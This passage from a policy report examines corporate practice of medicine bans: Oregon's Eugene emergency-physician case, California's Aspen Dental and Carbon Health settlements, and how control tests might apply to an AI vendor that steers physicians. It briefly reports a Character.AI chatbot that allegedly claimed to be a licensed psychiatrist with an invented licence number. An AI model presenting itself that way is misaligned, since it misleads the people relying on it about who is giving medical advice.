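Two days later, on 6 May, the parties settled. PeaceHealth said it was negotiating a three-year contract with the local group for two of the hospitals and would keep employing physicians directly at the third, as Eckert reported in *With ApolloMD out, PeaceHealth changes its plan* (2026). Ben Bowman, the legislator who drafted SB 951, said, "Less than a year after it passed, Oregon's law worked."

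That is only partly right. The law gave the local physicians a claim, a quick hearing and the chance to question ApolloMD's chief executive under oath, and the settlement came four weeks after they asked for the injunction. But PeaceHealth was under other pressure too. More than 6,800 people had signed a petition supporting the group, and the governor and the speaker of the state's House had met PeaceHealth's chief executive and asked for progress by 8 May. The company had also put its top Oregon executive on leave in April amid allegations that the executive had tried to dictate patient care. It is not known which of these pressures led to the settlement.

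The court also did not rule on what counts as de facto control. The judge's remarks bind no other court, and ApolloMD denies interfering with its doctors. Dan McGee, the physician who leads the group, told NPR, "You see 14 of their lawyers sitting there and you see three of ours" (Michigan Public, *Oregon ER doctors win a 'David and Goliath' battle*, 2026). With that many lawyers, ApolloMD is unlikely to come to its next hearing without a contract.

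The missing contracts also exposed a possible weakness in the statute. According to Elliott and colleagues, its restrictions apply when a company manages a practice under a written contract for money, so a company that signed nothing could argue that they don't apply to it. The judge doubted that the handshake agreement met the law's requirements, but the case settled before anyone had to resolve the point. The legislature could close the gap by removing the word "written".

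### Aspen Dental

In California, the state itself investigated and negotiated. On 7 May 2026, the day after the Eugene settlement, the attorney general announced an agreement with Aspen Dental, a private-equity-owned company that supports more than a thousand dental offices, 19 of them in California. According to Ropes & Gray's *California AG Settlement with Aspen Highlights Heightened Scrutiny of CPOD Structures* (2026), the allegations included breaches of the new SB 351 and of the state's older ban on the corporate practice of dentistry.

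The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Announces Settlement with Aspen Dental* (2026) alleges that Aspen chose, bought and staffed the dental offices and decided details as small as the artwork in the bathrooms. It also alleges that Aspen paid hygienists $50 for each set of clear aligners they sold to a new patient and $100 for each set they sold to an existing patient. Aspen admitted no wrongdoing but agreed to pay $2 million in penalties and $300,000 in restitution to patients, and to accept 36 months of monitoring.

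The money comes to about $121,000 for each Californian office. The conditions will probably cost Aspen more. It is barred from replacing a practice's owner with a dentist of its choosing, tying its fees to revenue or paying clinicians for sales. Under the California Attorney General's *Stipulation for Entry of Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction* (2026), Aspen must also renegotiate its services and fees with every practice owner each year. If they can't agree in the time allowed, the contract ends, and the owner can buy the equipment at fair market value and, if the landlord consents, keep the premises. These terms are designed to prevent what happened in the invented practice, where the owner who dropped the management company lost everything needed to treat patients.

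One paragraph covers the automated systems that Aspen supplies for treatment planning or billing. The software must itemise each plan, show what Aspen believes the patient's insurer will cover, and state that patients can usually refuse one item and still receive the rest. The patient must sign before work starts. These rules would help a patient notice an unnecessary aligner, but they don't control which treatments the software proposes to the dentist. Another paragraph forbids Aspen to encourage clinicians, other than the practice's owner, to sell any product, and a regulator could argue that a prompt on a screen is encouragement.

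Dentaltown's *California Settlement With Aspen Dental Sets Template for State Enforcement* counts the California settlement as Aspen's third major settlement with a state. In 2015 Aspen paid New York $450,000 over corporate practice and fee splitting, and the New York Attorney General's *A.G. Schneiderman Announces Settlement With Aspen Dental Management* said the settlement barred it from making decisions about patients' care there. Four years later Aspen entered California and, if the state's allegations are true, again ran practices that dentists were supposed to control. A settlement in one state evidently doesn't make a national company change its model everywhere, and California's terms apply only in California.

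### Carbon Health

The second Californian case involved physicians. Carbon Health, which managed more than 80 clinics in eight states, had raised nearly $600 million in venture capital before it went bankrupt. Besides the loans described earlier, *California AG Settlement Again Targets Friendly PC Model* (Watkins, 2026) describes a requirement that its practices get the company's consent for any purchase, debt or contract above $1,000. The company could also hand a practice to another physician if it decided that keeping the current owner would impair its services. One public statement by its executives began, "We're going to own the clinics."

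The settlement, announced on 26 June 2026, requires the company to give up control of the practices and any ownership interest in them. The company may still lend to them and take first claim on their assets, but only on conventional terms, and it can't insist on being their only lender. Physicians must control medical decisions and how the practices operate, according to the California Attorney General's press release on Carbon Health (2026). The agreement needed approval from a state court and the bankruptcy court.

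The state will probably collect less than the full $4.5 million penalty. Of the company's $4.4 million share, $4.02 million is an unsecured claim in the bankruptcy, so the state must share whatever is available with other unsecured creditors. If they received ten cents on the dollar, for example, the state would collect about $402,000 of that claim. With the $375,000 that ranks ahead of unsecured claims and the $100,000 due from the co-founder, Eren Bali, the total would be about $877,000.

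Lawyers disagree about what Bali's penalty means. Watkins takes it as a sign that the state will pursue executives personally as well as their companies. DLA Piper suggests that it may partly reflect doubt that the state could collect anything from a bankrupt company. Either way, other executives now have a personal reason to read their companies' contracts.

The law firm Foley & Lardner notes that the state did not allege any inappropriate medical care, and that Carbon Health denies wrongdoing. The alleged harm to patients was financial, including double charges and false assurances that a clinic was in their insurer's network, and the state pursued those practices under consumer protection and billing laws. The state used the corporate practice ban to take the clinics away from the company, and could do so without finding any patient who had received bad treatment.

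### A power that nobody has used

Both settlements prohibit the management company from choosing a new owner for a practice at will. The legal basis for this prohibition is now before a California appeal court in *Art Center Holdings v. WCE CA Art*, the case of the fertility practice whose owner refused to dismiss a physician. In 2024 the trial judge wrote that a company that disagrees with a doctor "may simply replace any doctor-owner at will".

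Both sides in the appeal asked for a more permissive standard than that ruling set, so the attorney general filed a brief on 30 March 2026 to defend the ruling. The brief relies partly on a 2015 decision in which the court asked whether a lay company "exercises or has retained the right to exercise control" over a practice. It also stresses that these contracts are one-sided, because the company can end its contract with the owner and install someone else, while an owner who drops the company loses the practice.

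In the brief, the attorney general accepts that many management contracts are lawful. If a contract contains no right to replace the owner, the attorney general wants courts to weigh all the circumstances. The California Medical Association wants a similar approach in every case.

The law firm Benesch says that no court has directly decided whether merely having the right to replace the owner breaks the ban. This appeal may not decide it either, because the company in the fertility case did use its power, and the judges could rule against it on that ground without ruling on unused powers. The case was still pending on 31 July 2026, according to DLA Piper, and no decision seems to have followed.

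### States that kept their old rules

North Carolina enforces its ban without a new statute. Its medical board handles 30 to 40 corporate practice cases each year, but that is not the number of companies that gave up control. The board tells physicians that a management contract can be strong evidence that they own a practice in name only. If a physician loses a licence for lending their name to an investor, the investor can look for another physician, though each such case should make the next physician harder to recruit.

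North Carolina's legislators declined to go further in June 2026, when they let Senate Bill 570 fail. The bill would have barred physicians who own a practice from investing alongside lay people in the company that manages it. Similar bills have recently failed in Maine, Minnesota, New Hampshire and Washington. Rhode Island and New Mexico were considering similar bills when NPR reported on the Eugene case. Oregon's approach is therefore still unusual, even among states with a ban.

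### Why these cases got further

The older cases often depended on the details of each contract. California's settlements avoid that problem by forbidding the power to replace an owner at will, whether or not the company uses it, and Oregon has written much the same rule into law. But the rule isn't enough alone. In Eugene there was no contract to read, so the judge had to infer control from the bid, the recruiting and the testimony.

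Oregon also gave a right to sue to people with a strong reason to use it. A medical group about to lose its contract knows the market, has money at stake and can act within weeks, unlike most patients. The earlier lawsuit against the staffing company Envision also came from a group that had lost a hospital contract. Neither case reached a final ruling, but the staffing company withdrew in both.

Competitors sue to protect themselves, however. Eugene Emergency Physicians wanted to keep its contract, and a group that gave poor care could use the same law against a better rival that had made a paperwork mistake. Nothing in the case shows whether patients did better or worse with the local group than they would have with ApolloMD.

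Protecting speech may have helped too, though there is less evidence for this. Ten months after Oregon voided most gag clauses, the group told the court that some witnesses, including PeaceHealth employees, feared retaliation and were reluctant to give statements. One of the group's physicians, Jonas Pologe, worried that a doctor at ApolloMD who complained too much could stop getting shifts, which voiding a gag clause doesn't prevent. The law protects physicians, nurse practitioners and a few other clinicians, but not ordinary registered nurses, two of whom gave statements in the case.

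### What lenders and investors object to

Management companies often borrow to buy into practices, and their lenders want to know that the income will last. DLA Piper warns that lenders may see more risk in a company that can't secure a friendly successor to the practice's owner, charge a share of revenue or control as much of the practice as before. Loans could then become more expensive or harder to get, and private investment could shrink.

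In the invented practice, for example, the company paid $12 million for the equipment, lease and name and received about $2 million a year in return, so it needed roughly six years to recover its money. Under terms like Aspen's, the practice could leave after the first year if the two sides failed to agree on a new fee. The company could sell the equipment back at fair market value, but it might get far less than $12 million. A careful lender would therefore lend less, the company would offer the founders a lower price, and some practices would find no buyer.

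Supporters of the ban can answer that the income was secure only because the physicians couldn't leave, which the ban is supposed to prevent. That is a good answer where a company bought a healthy practice to take its profit, but it is less reassuring for a practice that needs outside money to stay open. Opponents of Oregon's bill warned legislators that many practices need it.

The industry also complains that the law is uncertain. Saran, Scalzo and colleagues (2026), in *The Recent California AG Settlement Is a Wake-Up Call*, suggest that some of the attorney general's positions in the Aspen case may go beyond current California law. A company under investigation may well accept such terms to avoid a trial, and lawyers then advise its competitors to follow the same terms, although no judge has tested them. Oregon's law is also uncertain because its list of controlling decisions isn't exhaustive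 and regulators have issued no detailed guidance. A ruling in the Eugene case would have helped companies as well as physicians.

It is too early to know whether investors are leaving. NPR asked three of the largest staffing companies, Envision, TeamHealth and USACS, whether the law had changed their plans for Oregon, and all declined to answer. Of the three, only TeamHealth operates there. Most existing arrangements in the state don't have to comply until 2029, which gives their owners time to restructure, sell or ask the legislature for another exemption.

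## Whether legal tests of control fit software

Oregon's corporate practice ban helped the emergency physicians in Eugene keep their work, and no state has a stricter one, so it is a good test of how such a ban would affect an AI vendor.

In a hypothetical practice in Salem, Oregon, twelve physicians own all the shares in their professional corporation. A vendor gives them a free AI assistant that drafts a note for each visit, suggests billing codes, ranks treatments when a physician asks about a patient, and stores the practice's records. Drug makers and laboratories pay the vendor for advertisements beside the rankings. The physicians agreed online to terms that let the vendor change the software at any time.

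### Oregon's list, item by item

Oregon's ORS 676.555, as given in Counsel Stack's *§ 676.555*, bars a management company from exercising de facto control over a practice's administrative, business or clinical operations in a way that affects the practice's clinical decisions or the nature or quality of its care. De facto control includes "exercising ultimate decision-making authority" over any of eight matters.

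The statute doesn't define that phrase, but in ordinary English, whoever has ultimate authority over a matter has the last word when people disagree about it. If a management company wants 15-minute visits and the physicians can insist on 30 minutes, the physicians have the authority, however often they take the company's advice. The section also lets the company "assist" with all eight matters, as long as its help doesn't amount to de facto control. But to decide whether control is "de facto," a judge must look at what really happens, and the eight matters are only examples.

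Assume for the moment that the Salem vendor counts as a management company.

| Matter on Oregon's list | What the assistant does | Does the law reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' hiring, dismissal, schedules and pay | Nothing | No |
| Staffing levels and time per patient | Nothing | No |
| Diagnostic coding | Suggests codes | Only if codes go out without a physician's decision |
| Clinical standards and policies | Ranks treatments | Probably not, while physicians can choose another treatment |
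| Billing and collection policy | Prepares codes for bills | Probably not |
| Advertising the practice under another company's name | Nothing | No |
| Prices of clinicians' services | Nothing | No |
| Contracts with insurers and other outsiders | Nothing | No, unless it starts to deal with them itself |

Coding is the closest match between the legal tests and software. A practice whose 12 physicians each see about 20 patients a day, 220 days a year, has about 52,800 visits a year. If an update nobody at the practice asked for led its AI assistant to suggest a better-paid visit code in 5% of them, and that code paid $40 more, the practice would collect an extra $105,600 a year. A physician would still have approved each of the 2,640 codes. A judge might also confine "diagnostic coding" to the codes for a patient's illnesses and leave out the codes for the length or complexity of a visit.

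The vendor can steer physicians most through the ranking of treatments, but the law handles the ranking poorly. A clinical standard is one a practice expects its physicians to follow, and nobody expects the Salem physicians to follow the ranking. The vendor would come closer to setting a standard if the practice made the top-ranked treatment its policy and the vendor could then change which treatment ranked first.

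The advertising item bars a company from promoting a practice's services under the name of a business that isn't a medical practice. It would apply to the vendor if it offered patients appointments under its own brand, but not to the drug advertisements that pay for the assistant.

Oregon's list also leaves out medical records. California's SB 351 reserves six activities to physicians, including owning patient records or deciding what they contain. The Salem vendor stores the records and writes the first draft of every note.

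The item on contracts may become more important as vendors sell AI agents that carry out tasks. It covers "performing" a contract with an insurer or another third party, as well as negotiating one. If the assistant sent claims to insurers or orders to a laboratory without anyone at the practice deciding on them, the state could argue that the vendor was performing the practice's contracts. Oregon's list is therefore a better fit for software that carries out tasks than for software that only gives advice.

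### Is the vendor a management company at all?

The table rests on a doubtful assumption. Oregon defines a management company as one that provides management services to a practice "under a written agreement, and in return for monetary compensation". The online terms would probably count as a written agreement, but the practice pays nothing.

The state could argue that the definition doesn't specify who has to pay, and that the vendor earns advertising revenue because the practice uses its product. The argument is weak because advertisers pay for the physicians' attention, and nobody pays for the notes. The practice may also give the vendor valuable data, but that is not a payment of money.

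A vendor that charges each physician $50 a month and takes no advertising would meet the payment condition, while a vendor funded by drug makers probably would not. The vendor with more reason to steer physicians would therefore face the weaker rule.

Selling only software is less of an obstacle. Management services include payroll, human resources and any other administrative or business service that supports the practice's medical work, and drafting notes and storing records fit that description. It is less clear whether ranking treatments does, because the definition excludes anything that amounts to practising medicine. According to Hooper Lundy, Oregon's law targets digital health companies as well as private equity, and management companies often supply a practice with a technology platform along with their other services.

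A vendor that the Salem practice doesn't pay could still come under the law through a management company. The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *House Bill 3410* (2025) added contractors to the people and businesses whose control the section limits. If a management company hired the vendor to supply the practice, the vendor would be the management company's contractor, and the ban on de facto control would apply to it. But the amendment didn't add contractors to the section's list of those whom a practice or clinician can sue. The practice could sue the management company, but it would be up to the state to pursue the vendor.

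The section also protects the management company, which may advise a practice and give "direction" about contracts with suppliers and vendors. It could apparently tell the Salem physicians which assistant to adopt. The company would break the law only if that direction, or the way it set up the software, gave it de facto control over their care.

Another Oregon rule, FlawFinder's *Oregon Revised Statutes Chapter 58 § 58.500*, lets a medical professional corporation give up control over its operations only through an agreement among its physician shareholders and for the benefit of a majority of them. It applies even if the other side receives no money. But a prosecutor would first have to show that the practice gave up control when it began to use the assistant, and the practice, not the vendor, would be in breach.

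Several exemptions would narrow the law's reach further:

- **Hospitals.** Because hospitals and their clinics are exempt, a vendor that offers the same assistant throughout a hospital system has nothing to fear from the list.
- **Physician-owned vendors.** The section exempts a practice that owns most of its management company. If the Salem practice bought a majority of the vendor, it could keep taking drug makers' money.

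The partial exemption for telemedicine companies lifts only the limits on owning and voting shares. It doesn't cover a vendor that only supplies software to the Salem practice, because that vendor isn't practising telemedicine. It would apply if the vendor opened an online clinic for Oregon patients. The vendor's medical director, with an Oregon licence, could then own most of the clinic, which is how a friendly physician arrangement begins. The vendor still couldn't make the final decisions on visit length, coding or clinical standards.

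### Whether a click settles it

If the Salem vendor did count as a management company, it would answer most accusations by arguing that the physician made the final decisions. A physician clicked "accept" on the note, the codes and the treatment, and could have rejected each of them.

California has largely accepted this answer for office tasks. Hooper Lundy's *California Codifies Limitations on Private Equity Involvement in Health Care* explains that a late amendment to SB 351 lets an unlicensed company assist a physician with the six reserved activities if the physician retains "ultimate responsibility for, or approval of" them. Coding is one of the six, and a physician's click to accept a code suggested by software looks very much like approval.

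Oregon's judges would have more room to look beyond the fact that a physician clicked to approve a code. A judge might find from the logs that a physician approved 20 notes, with four codes each, in five minutes at the end of the day, which is less than four seconds a code. That would be good evidence that the physician didn't make a decision, but much weaker evidence that the vendor did, because the vendor never told anyone to hurry and authority that physicians neglect to use doesn't automatically pass to the company that wrote the suggestion.

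The vendor would also be doing more than assisting if the software sent the codes automatically unless someone objected within an hour, or if it required physicians to justify every rejection in writing but no acceptance. An employer that penalised physicians for rejecting suggestions would clearly have control, but the employer would then be in breach, not the vendor.

California's SB 351 has a more promising standard, which is interference. According to McDermott, the law forbids private equity groups and hedge funds "involved in any manner" with a medical or dental practice from interfering with professional judgment, for example over which diagnostic tests are appropriate. A company can interfere without making the final decision. The law's allowance for assistance concerns the six reserved activities, so a clinician's click to approve might not excuse a company that interfered with the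 choice of a test. But the law covers only those investors. It could apply to a fund that owned an AI vendor, if supplying free software counts as being "involved", but not to a vendor owned by its founders or by a drug company.

### Power that the vendor hasn't used

Oregon's list covers the exercise of authority, but the California attorney general objects to removal clauses even when a company has never used them. The trial judge in the fertility case took the same view, writing that "even the presence of such agreements" was unlawful because they put doctors in "an untenable position", according to Sidley's *Corporate Practice of Medicine Update* (2026).

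An AI vendor has a lot of power that it doesn't use. The Salem vendor, for example, can change its model overnight, which would change the order of every treatment list the twelve physicians see the next day. Terms that allow this are standard in the software industry, but the law firm WSGR quotes the attorney general's view that being "common or customary" doesn't make a contract legal.

The comparison fails because an unused removal clause does its harm by making the owner afraid of losing the practice. A silent update doesn't cause that fear, because nobody at the practice knows about it. The Salem physicians' loyalties remain undivided even as the information they rely on changes, so a judge who followed the California reasoning closely would not find them in an untenable position.

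Control over a default setting depends on who can change it. If the practice's manager can reorder the treatment list by price, the practice holds that power even though it has chosen not to use it, but if only the vendor can reorder the list, the vendor holds it. A court could check this in the settings menu, so defaults are the easiest part of the software to fit into a test of reserved control.

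The attorney general's other objection, that an owner who drops the management company loses the practice, fits software better, because customers also lose something by leaving a vendor, though less. If the Salem practice has records for 30,000 patients and moving them to another system costs $10 a patient, leaving would cost $300,000, or $25,000 for each physician. The practice would put up with a good deal of advertising, or a rather worse ranking, before paying that much to leave a free product.

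A medical practice spends money and effort whenever it replaces a useful supplier, including its bank or telephone company. A ban on everything that makes switching harder would be absurd, so a legislature would have to name the obstacles that matter, such as charging for records or handing them over in a format that nobody else can read. Federal rules against "information blocking" already restrict this conduct by developers of certified record systems.

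Another drawback of the reserved-power theory is that the California Attorney General treats doctors who sign an unlawful contract as having aided the violation. If that reasoning covered a vendor's terms of service, the Salem physicians would have put their licences at risk by clicking "agree" to an assistant's terms, which they couldn't negotiate. A new rule for software would have to expressly protect doctors in that position.

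None of this is settled even for management companies, because the appeal court does not seem to have ruled yet. *Attorney General Bonta Files Amicus Brief in Defense of California’s Ban* (2026) states that management companies "are vendors" that may not "exert undue influence" on licensed professionals. This wording is broad enough to cover an AI vendor, but it comes from a press release.

### What states have used against AI so far

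States that have acted against AI companies have relied mostly on laws against practising without a licence or using a professional title without one.

Pennsylvania's suit over the chatbot with the invented licence number uses both ideas. The defendant, Character Technologies, runs Character.AI, where people can talk to more than 18 million characters, all created by users, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When an AI Chatbot Calls Itself a Doctor* (2026). A state investigator talked to one that presented itself as a psychiatrist. According to Michigan Public (2026), it claimed a degree from Imperial College London and licences in Britain and Pennsylvania. When they discussed whether medication might help, it allegedly said that an assessment was "within my remit as a Doctor". The state sued on 1 May 2026 under its Medical Practice Act and, according to Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's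 *Shapiro Administration Sues Character.AI Over Fake Medical Claim*, asked for a preliminary injunction.

California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, applies the state's restrictions on medical titles to companies that develop or deploy AI. An AI product and its advertising may not imply that a licensed person is providing the care or advice when none is. Professional licensing boards can enforce the law, and each use of a forbidden term is a separate offence.

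Other states have concentrated on therapy. An Illinois law of August 2025 forbids companies to offer therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Nevada passed a similar ban the same year, with penalties of up to $15,000. Utah regulates mental health chatbots instead of banning them. Its law comes closest to addressing steering, because it requires a chatbot that advertises a product during a conversation to identify the advertisement and disclose any sponsorship.

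These rules are easier to enforce than a test of control. An investigator can open an account, ask a chatbot whether it is a doctor and save the answer. The Salem assistant would pass every such check because it never claims to be a physician and only physicians use it. Utah's sponsorship rule protects members of the public who use a chatbot, so it wouldn't help a physician who reads a sponsored ranking.

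The gap is clearest in the Illinois law. Therapists may not let AI talk to clients as a therapist would, but they may use AI-written treatment plans that they have reviewed and approved. If a company that sold an anxiety app had paid to appear in those plans, the plans would still be lawful once the therapist approved them. Legislators have relied on a licensed human to guard against AI's dangers, but commercial steering works by influencing that human's decisions.

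### A control test written for software

A legislature that wanted to apply the ban to vendors would need a new test, because adding "AI vendor" to Oregon's definition would leave the eight matters and the last-word rule as they are. In plain words, the new test might read like this:

1. **Who it covers.** Any company that offers software to licensed professionals for use in decisions about patients, whoever pays for the software and whether or not anyone does.
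2. **Which powers count.** Deciding, without the practice's agreement, which options the software shows or leaves out, their order, what it ticks in advance, or what it drafts for the record. Making it unreasonably costly for a practice to leave with its records also counts.
3. **Which interest counts.** The company, its affiliates or its sponsors earn more from some of those options than from others.
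4. **What approval is worth.** A professional's approval is a defence only if the screen showed the other suitable options and the company's interest, and rejecting the suggestion was as easy as accepting it.
5. **Who answers for it.** The company does. A professional who used the software in good faith has not aided a violation.

The company would break the rule if it held any of the powers together with the interest. As with a removal clause, the state wouldn't have to prove that the company had used those powers.

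Under this test, the Salem vendor would be in breach because it chooses the order of treatments and advertisers pay it to promote some of them. The subscription vendor that takes no outside money could update its model every night, because it has no stake in which drug the physician picks. A vendor that owned a laboratory could still sell software, but it would have to let each practice set the list of tests.

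Oregon's ban, the strictest in the country, would probably not have covered Practice Fusion's alert, the one proven case of steering. Practice Fusion gave its record system to doctors free, so it probably would not have met the ban's payment condition. Clinicians chose from a menu, so they still made the final decision. Setting a clinical standard is the only item on Oregon's list that comes close to what the company did, and a menu of suggestions is hard to call a standard. The test above would have covered the alert, because Practice Fusion chose the menu's contents and Purdue paid for them.

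The draft has weak points. It does not cover general chatbots and search engines, which physicians use, unless their owners offer them to professionals. The defence for approval depends on which other options were suitable, a medical question on which experts often disagree. The draft would also apply to a vendor that sells labelled advertisements and keeps them completely separate from its rankings. That may be too harsh, but an exemption for separated advertising would be ineffective unless the state could check the separation.

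### Influence without an order

Better wording would not remove the main difficulty, which is that legal tests of control depend on identifying a disagreement between the physician and the company and determining who prevailed. In the fertility case, the owner refused to dismiss a colleague and lost the practice. A slanted ranking involves no such disagreement, so all twelve Salem physicians could truthfully swear that nobody had ever overruled them.

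A court would have to ask what the Salem physicians would have prescribed if the list had been in a different order, and a single practice treats too few patients to show this. Suppose the physicians start 200 patients a year on one of two equally suitable drugs. With a neutral list, about 100 would get each drug. If a slanted list raised the sponsor's share to 55%, about 110 would get its drug. Chance alone commonly moves such a total by about seven in either direction, so a year's prescriptions couldn't prove that the list had influenced the physicians.

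Across 1,000 similar practices, the sponsor's drug would go to about 110,000 patients instead of 100,000, and chance would account for only a few hundred of the extra patients. Nobody could detect the influence in Salem, but it would be clear across all of the vendor's customers. Oregon's statute addresses control over one practice at a time, so a law for software would have to let a regulator combine the records of many practices, as the Cicero Institute's bill does by allowing pattern audits.

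Even then, the regulator would have proved only influence, not control. In Salem, 90 of the 200 patients still got the rival drug, and a company that controlled the practice could have had its own drug prescribed to all of them. A legislature could replace "control" with "influence", but guidelines, journals, colleagues and drug companies' sales staff all influence physicians, so the test would need a limit. The most workable limit is to cover only companies with a financial stake in the choice, which would bring the test close to the rules on payments that other reformers prefer.

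## What the ban costs and what it protects

Critics have argued since the 1970s that the corporate practice ban mainly protects physicians from competition. Supporters answer that patients suffer when investors run medical care. Both sides have good evidence, but most of it comes from studies that did not examine the ban itself.

### The antitrust case against the AMA

Critics of the ban can quote the AMA's own ethical code. *Be Not Afraid of Change* (Huberfeld, 2004) reprints a 1930s passage in which the AMA condemned any arrangement that let a lay employer profit directly from a physician's work. The AMA called such arrangements harmful to the public, but also "unfair competition with the profession at large".

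In December 1975 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law, filed a complaint against the AMA. The AMA's rules discouraged physicians from working on salary for hospitals and other lay institutions, and from forming partnerships with non-physicians. The commission found that these rules held back competition from group health plans and hospitals, and stopped physicians from choosing their own form of business. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld those findings by two votes to one in *American Medical Association v. Federal Trade Commission* (1980). It enforced an order that forbids the AMA to obstruct a medical organisation by calling it unethical for non-physicians to own or manage it. The Supreme Court split 4–4 in 1982, which left the ruling in place. By then, according to the FTC's history of the case, the AMA no longer claimed that its conduct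 had been lawful and disputed only the commission's jurisdiction.

The ruling is limited evidence against the ban. It applies to a private association's ethical rules, so the states' own bans survived it, and the judges didn't decide whether patients fared better or worse under lay employers. The dissenting judge pointed out that the AMA had already changed its position. Its 1977 rules let physicians accept employment as long as they were not "subjected to lay interference on professional matters". In effect, the AMA had kept the control rule and given up much of the ownership rule.

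### Cheaper glasses

The commission's staff also measured what restrictions on lay business cost consumers in optometry, the trade behind several of the early court cases on the ban. Researchers bought eye examinations and glasses in cities with different laws. In testimony to Florida legislators, staff of the FTC (1986) reported that the average price in 1977 was $94.46 in cities with neither optical chains nor advertising, and $70.72 in cities with both. The staff attributed a little over half of that 33.6% difference to the absence of chains and the rest to the absence of advertising.

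Quality was the same in both kinds of city. The researchers checked how thorough the examinations were, whether the prescriptions were accurate, how well the glasses were made, and how often optometrists prescribed unnecessary glasses.

That last measure is the closest anyone has come to testing whether a lay company with a product to sell distorts professional judgment. An optical chain earns money from unnecessary glasses, yet people in cities with chains were no more likely to get them. The result is reassuring, but an eye test is unusually easy to check because another optometrist can measure the same eyes the next day. A physician's choice between two drugs that suit a patient equally well can't be checked this way, because there is no single correct prescription to compare it with.

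### The argument that the ban blocks better care

Economic critics say the ban also rules out useful ways of organising care. *Corporate Medicine*, from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, gives the example of a physician and an unlicensed partner who want to form a company in which the physician treats patients and the partner runs the business. States that enforce the ban forbid this arrangement. Differences between states' rules also make it harder to offer care across state lines.

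Huberfeld makes a legal case for abolishing the ban through federal legislation. Huberfeld argues that the ban does not keep financial motives out of medicine, because physicians already respond to money, which is why there are laws against referring patients to their own businesses. Huberfeld also argues that modern care depends on physicians, hospitals and insurers working together, and that the ban hinders this without making care safer.

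Winegarden (2026), in *How Government Policy Is Consolidating the Practice of Medicine*, argues that stricter bans help hospitals. By the AMA's estimate, Medicare's payments to physicians fell 33% between 2001 and 2025 after inflation, and Medicare pays hospitals more than independent practices for the same outpatient services. A practice short of money can turn to a management company or sell to a hospital. If a state restricts management companies and exempts hospitals, more practices will sell to hospitals.

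The argument is plausible, but Winegarden has no data showing that practices in strict states sell to hospitals more often. Winegarden prefers California's SB 351 because it bars investors from interfering with clinical judgment and leaves the structure of the business alone. But California is a poor test of that lighter approach because its older, stricter ban still applies.

### What happens when companies buy

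The best evidence that lay control harms patients comes from private equity. Kannan, Bruch and Song (2023), in *Changes in Hospital Adverse Events and Patient Outcomes Associated With Private Equity Acquisition*, compared Medicare patients at 51 hospitals acquired by private equity firms to patients at 259 similar hospitals. After the acquisitions, complications such as falls and bloodstream infections rose 25.4% relative to the comparison group, or about one extra complication for every 2,200 stays. Deaths within 30 days of discharge did not rise. Results for nursing homes are worse. Gupta, Howell and colleagues (2024), in *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare*, estimated that going to a private equity-owned home raised Medicare patients' short-term death rate by about 11%, and found that these homes cut nurse staffing.

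The evidence on physicians' practices is mostly about prices. Singh, Song and colleagues (2022) followed 578 dermatology, gastroenterology and ophthalmology practices after private equity firms bought them, and found that insurers paid them 11% more per claim relative to 2,874 similar practices. *Measuring private equity penetration and consolidation in emergency medicine and anesthesiology* cites evidence that large investor-owned staffing companies raised prices in those two specialties.

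Most states let hospitals buy physician practices, and hospitals also raise prices when they do. GAO's *Health Care Consolidation* (2025), a review of published studies by Congress's audit agency, found that these purchases can increase prices and spending, while the quality of care stays the same or falls. It could not tell how they affect access. According to Becker's ASC Review's *Physician practice consolidation skyrocketing*, the studies found office visits about 17% more expensive after consolidation and physicians' prices for childbirth about 15% higher. The Progressive Policy Institute's *Fixing a Broken System* (2025) adds that hospital purchases erode physicians' autonomy, which the ban is supposed to protect.

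Hospitals dispute this. A spokesman for the American Hospital Association, quoted by the Advisory Board (2025), said that joining a hospital gives practices investment, better electronic records and a way to keep care available in rural areas. The Berkeley Research Group's *California's Ban on Physician Employment by Hospitals* (2022), which the state's hospital association publishes on its website, describes a comparison of 803 hospitals that began employing physicians with 2,085 that didn't. The comparison found that employing physicians did not change death rates, readmissions or patient satisfaction.

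Hospital chains that buy other hospitals show a similar pattern. In *The Corporatization of Independent Hospitals*, Andreyeva, Gupta and colleagues (2023) studied more than 100 independent hospitals that joined chains. The acquired hospitals' prices rose more than those of comparable hospitals, and their costs fell mainly because they employed fewer people. Fuse Brown and Hall conclude that it remains unclear whether private equity is fundamentally worse than other buyers.

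Lay companies lowered prices in optometry but raised them in medicine, most likely because optical chains opened new shops that competed with local optometrists, while hospitals and investors mostly bought existing practices. Buying rivals reduces competition and gives the buyer more bargaining power with insurers. A group owned entirely by physicians could do the same without breaking the ban, so the evidence on prices supports closer antitrust review at least as well as it supports the ban.

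None of these studies is about software. Private equity owners harmed patients partly by cutting staff, and buyers of practices raised prices by bargaining with insurers. An AI vendor doesn't employ a practice's nurses or negotiate its fees. The studies show that owners who need a quick return will change whatever they control, and a vendor controls what its software recommends. But we can't estimate from them how much a vendor would change those recommendations, or how many patients it would affect.

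### States with and without a ban

Nobody appears to have published a study comparing quality, access or prices in states with a strict ban and states with a weak one or none. This is the largest gap in the evidence on the ban, because such a comparison is the obvious way to judge it. The Berkeley Research Group found no evidence of better care in states with bans, but that mostly reflects how little research has been done.

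Comparing practice ownership across states is a crude way to judge the bans. The research by Zhu and colleagues described earlier found no direct link between clear bans and less corporate ownership. *Trends in Private Equity Acquisition of Pain Management Practices* counted 69 practices that private equity firms had bought. Texas, which has a ban, had the most with ten, followed by Florida, which has no general ban, with eight. Both are large states with many practices to buy. Virginia, which has no ban, had the highest share of pain physicians working in such practices, at 44%, but this was only 21 physicians.

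Only one careful study uses the differences between states' bans. *The Effect of Hospital–Physician Integration on Health Information Technology Adoption* (Lammers, 2012) examined 3,493 American hospitals in 2008, when some states' bans stopped certain hospitals from employing physicians.

| Hospitals in 2008 | Ban applied | Ban did not apply |
|---|---|---|
| Employed physicians | 15% | 40% |
| Used electronic medical records | 37% | 51% |
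| Let physicians enter orders by computer | 19% | 25% |
| Used financial modelling software | 30% | 28% |

Hospitals under a ban were more often for-profit and differed in other ways, so Lammers adjusted for size, ownership, location and other factors. The bans predated electronic records, and Lammers assumed they could affect a hospital's use of such records only by stopping it from employing physicians. On that assumption, employing physicians made a hospital 39 percentage points more likely to use electronic records and 24 points more likely to use computerised orders. It made no clear difference to financial software, which doesn't require physicians' cooperation.

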